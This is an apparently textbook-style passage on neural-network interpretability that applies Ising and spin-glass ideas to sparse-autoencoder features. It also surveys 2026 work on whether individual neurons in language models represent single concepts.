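In a real language model the features are unknown. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, which reverses the kind of compression seen in the toy model. It rewrites each of the language model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and each direction is a candidate feature.

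Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously, such as years, colours and temperatures. A language model often represents these along a curve or surface and not in a single direction. To find out which features describe the same curve, they set $s_i=+1$ if feature $i$ was active and $-1$ if it was not, and fitted the distribution

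$$P(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_ih_is_i\Big).$$

This is the Ising model, the general form of the spin systems above. Here we solve the inverse problem, inferring the couplings that would produce the observed spin states. The fields $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active, and the couplings $J_{ij}$ for direct dependence between two features.

| Couplings within a group | What the features do | Name |
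|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | A small fixed set is active together and describes the whole curve | Capture |
| Strongly negative | Each feature covers its own part of the curve | Shattering |
| Both signs | Many redundant features cover overlapping parts | Dilution |

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made from 48 known curves and surfaces. The fitted couplings formed blocks that matched the true groups. They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B, an open language model. The autoencoders needed far more features per curve than the curve had dimensions, so the researchers place them in the dilution regime.

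Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features, using three features each for colours, days of the week and temperature. The Ising couplings clearly separated the three concepts, as did the probability that one feature is active when another is, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. Direction overlaps determine crosstalk without showing which features belong together. A search using the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a previously unknown group that represents uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call such recovery unreliable because some features respond to several things, which blurs the signal.

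Couplings of both signs are necessary for the kind of glass described here, but not sufficient. Three mutually exclusive features have three negative couplings, and three spins cannot all differ, so the group is frustrated if no field acts on it. In a sparse autoencoder, strong negative fields keep nearly every feature silent, so the conflict hardly matters.

This effect is strong in the sparse autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used for the search, where about 64 of 32,768 features are active at a time. The average spin is then $-0.996$, so the freezing parameter $q$ is about 0.99 even if the features are independent. For the same reason, the average overlap between copies, which Li used for feedforward networks, would be close to 1 for any system with such sparse activity.

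Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless found in 1978 when the replica-symmetric state of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model becomes unstable in a field. The condition is

$$\sum_jJ_{ij}^2\;\overline{(1-\langle s\rangle^2)^2}>T^2 ,$$

where the bar denotes an average over spins. The fitted model has $T=1$. If all features are equally rare, the average is about $6\times10^{-5}$, so the squared couplings to each feature would have to add up to about 16,000. That would require couplings of size 1 to half of all the features. A glass across the whole set is therefore unlikely, although a group of frequently active features could still freeze.

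To test for a glass phase, a researcher could run many copies of the fitted model from independent starting states and subtract each feature's average before computing overlaps between copies. As in the Hopfield model, overlaps that stay broadly distributed as the number of features grows would point to a glass. They could also mean that the model has many ordinary states, one for each topic in the text. To distinguish the two, the researcher would have to check whether the low-energy states match combinations of features that occur in the data. If they do, the system resembles the retrieval phase more than a glass. Shuffling the couplings among pairs of features would provide a control. Bhalla and colleagues used the couplings only to group features and did not report such a test.

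### Whether neurons mix unrelated features

The hidden layer of the toy autoencoder has no preferred axes, because rotating all its directions together does not change the output. A transformer's feedforward blocks do have preferred axes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. If features are in superposition there, single neurons should be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

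Evidence from 2026 has weakened this view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata blames the earlier result on architectural problems and weak tools, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

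The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and easy to explain in a few words. In one large model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected blocks raised the loss by 2.9%.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it added the token "John", which is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and is the Gospel author's name. They also found that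 changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represented related concepts.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a network packs unrelated features into its neurons arbitrarily, but they don't rule out crosstalk between features elsewhere in the network. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and all of them add their output to the same 4,096-dimensional vector. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output directions must overlap even if each neuron has a single meaning. The toy model describes this shared vector better than it describes the neurons. The amount of crosstalk depends on how many neurons are active at once.

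The number of features active at once grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number needed per token still increased. In the theory of Guo and colleagues, the number of active features matters much more than their share, because the critical width is proportional to that number and depends only logarithmically on the total. A larger model therefore avoids additional crosstalk only if its width grows as fast as the number of features active at once.
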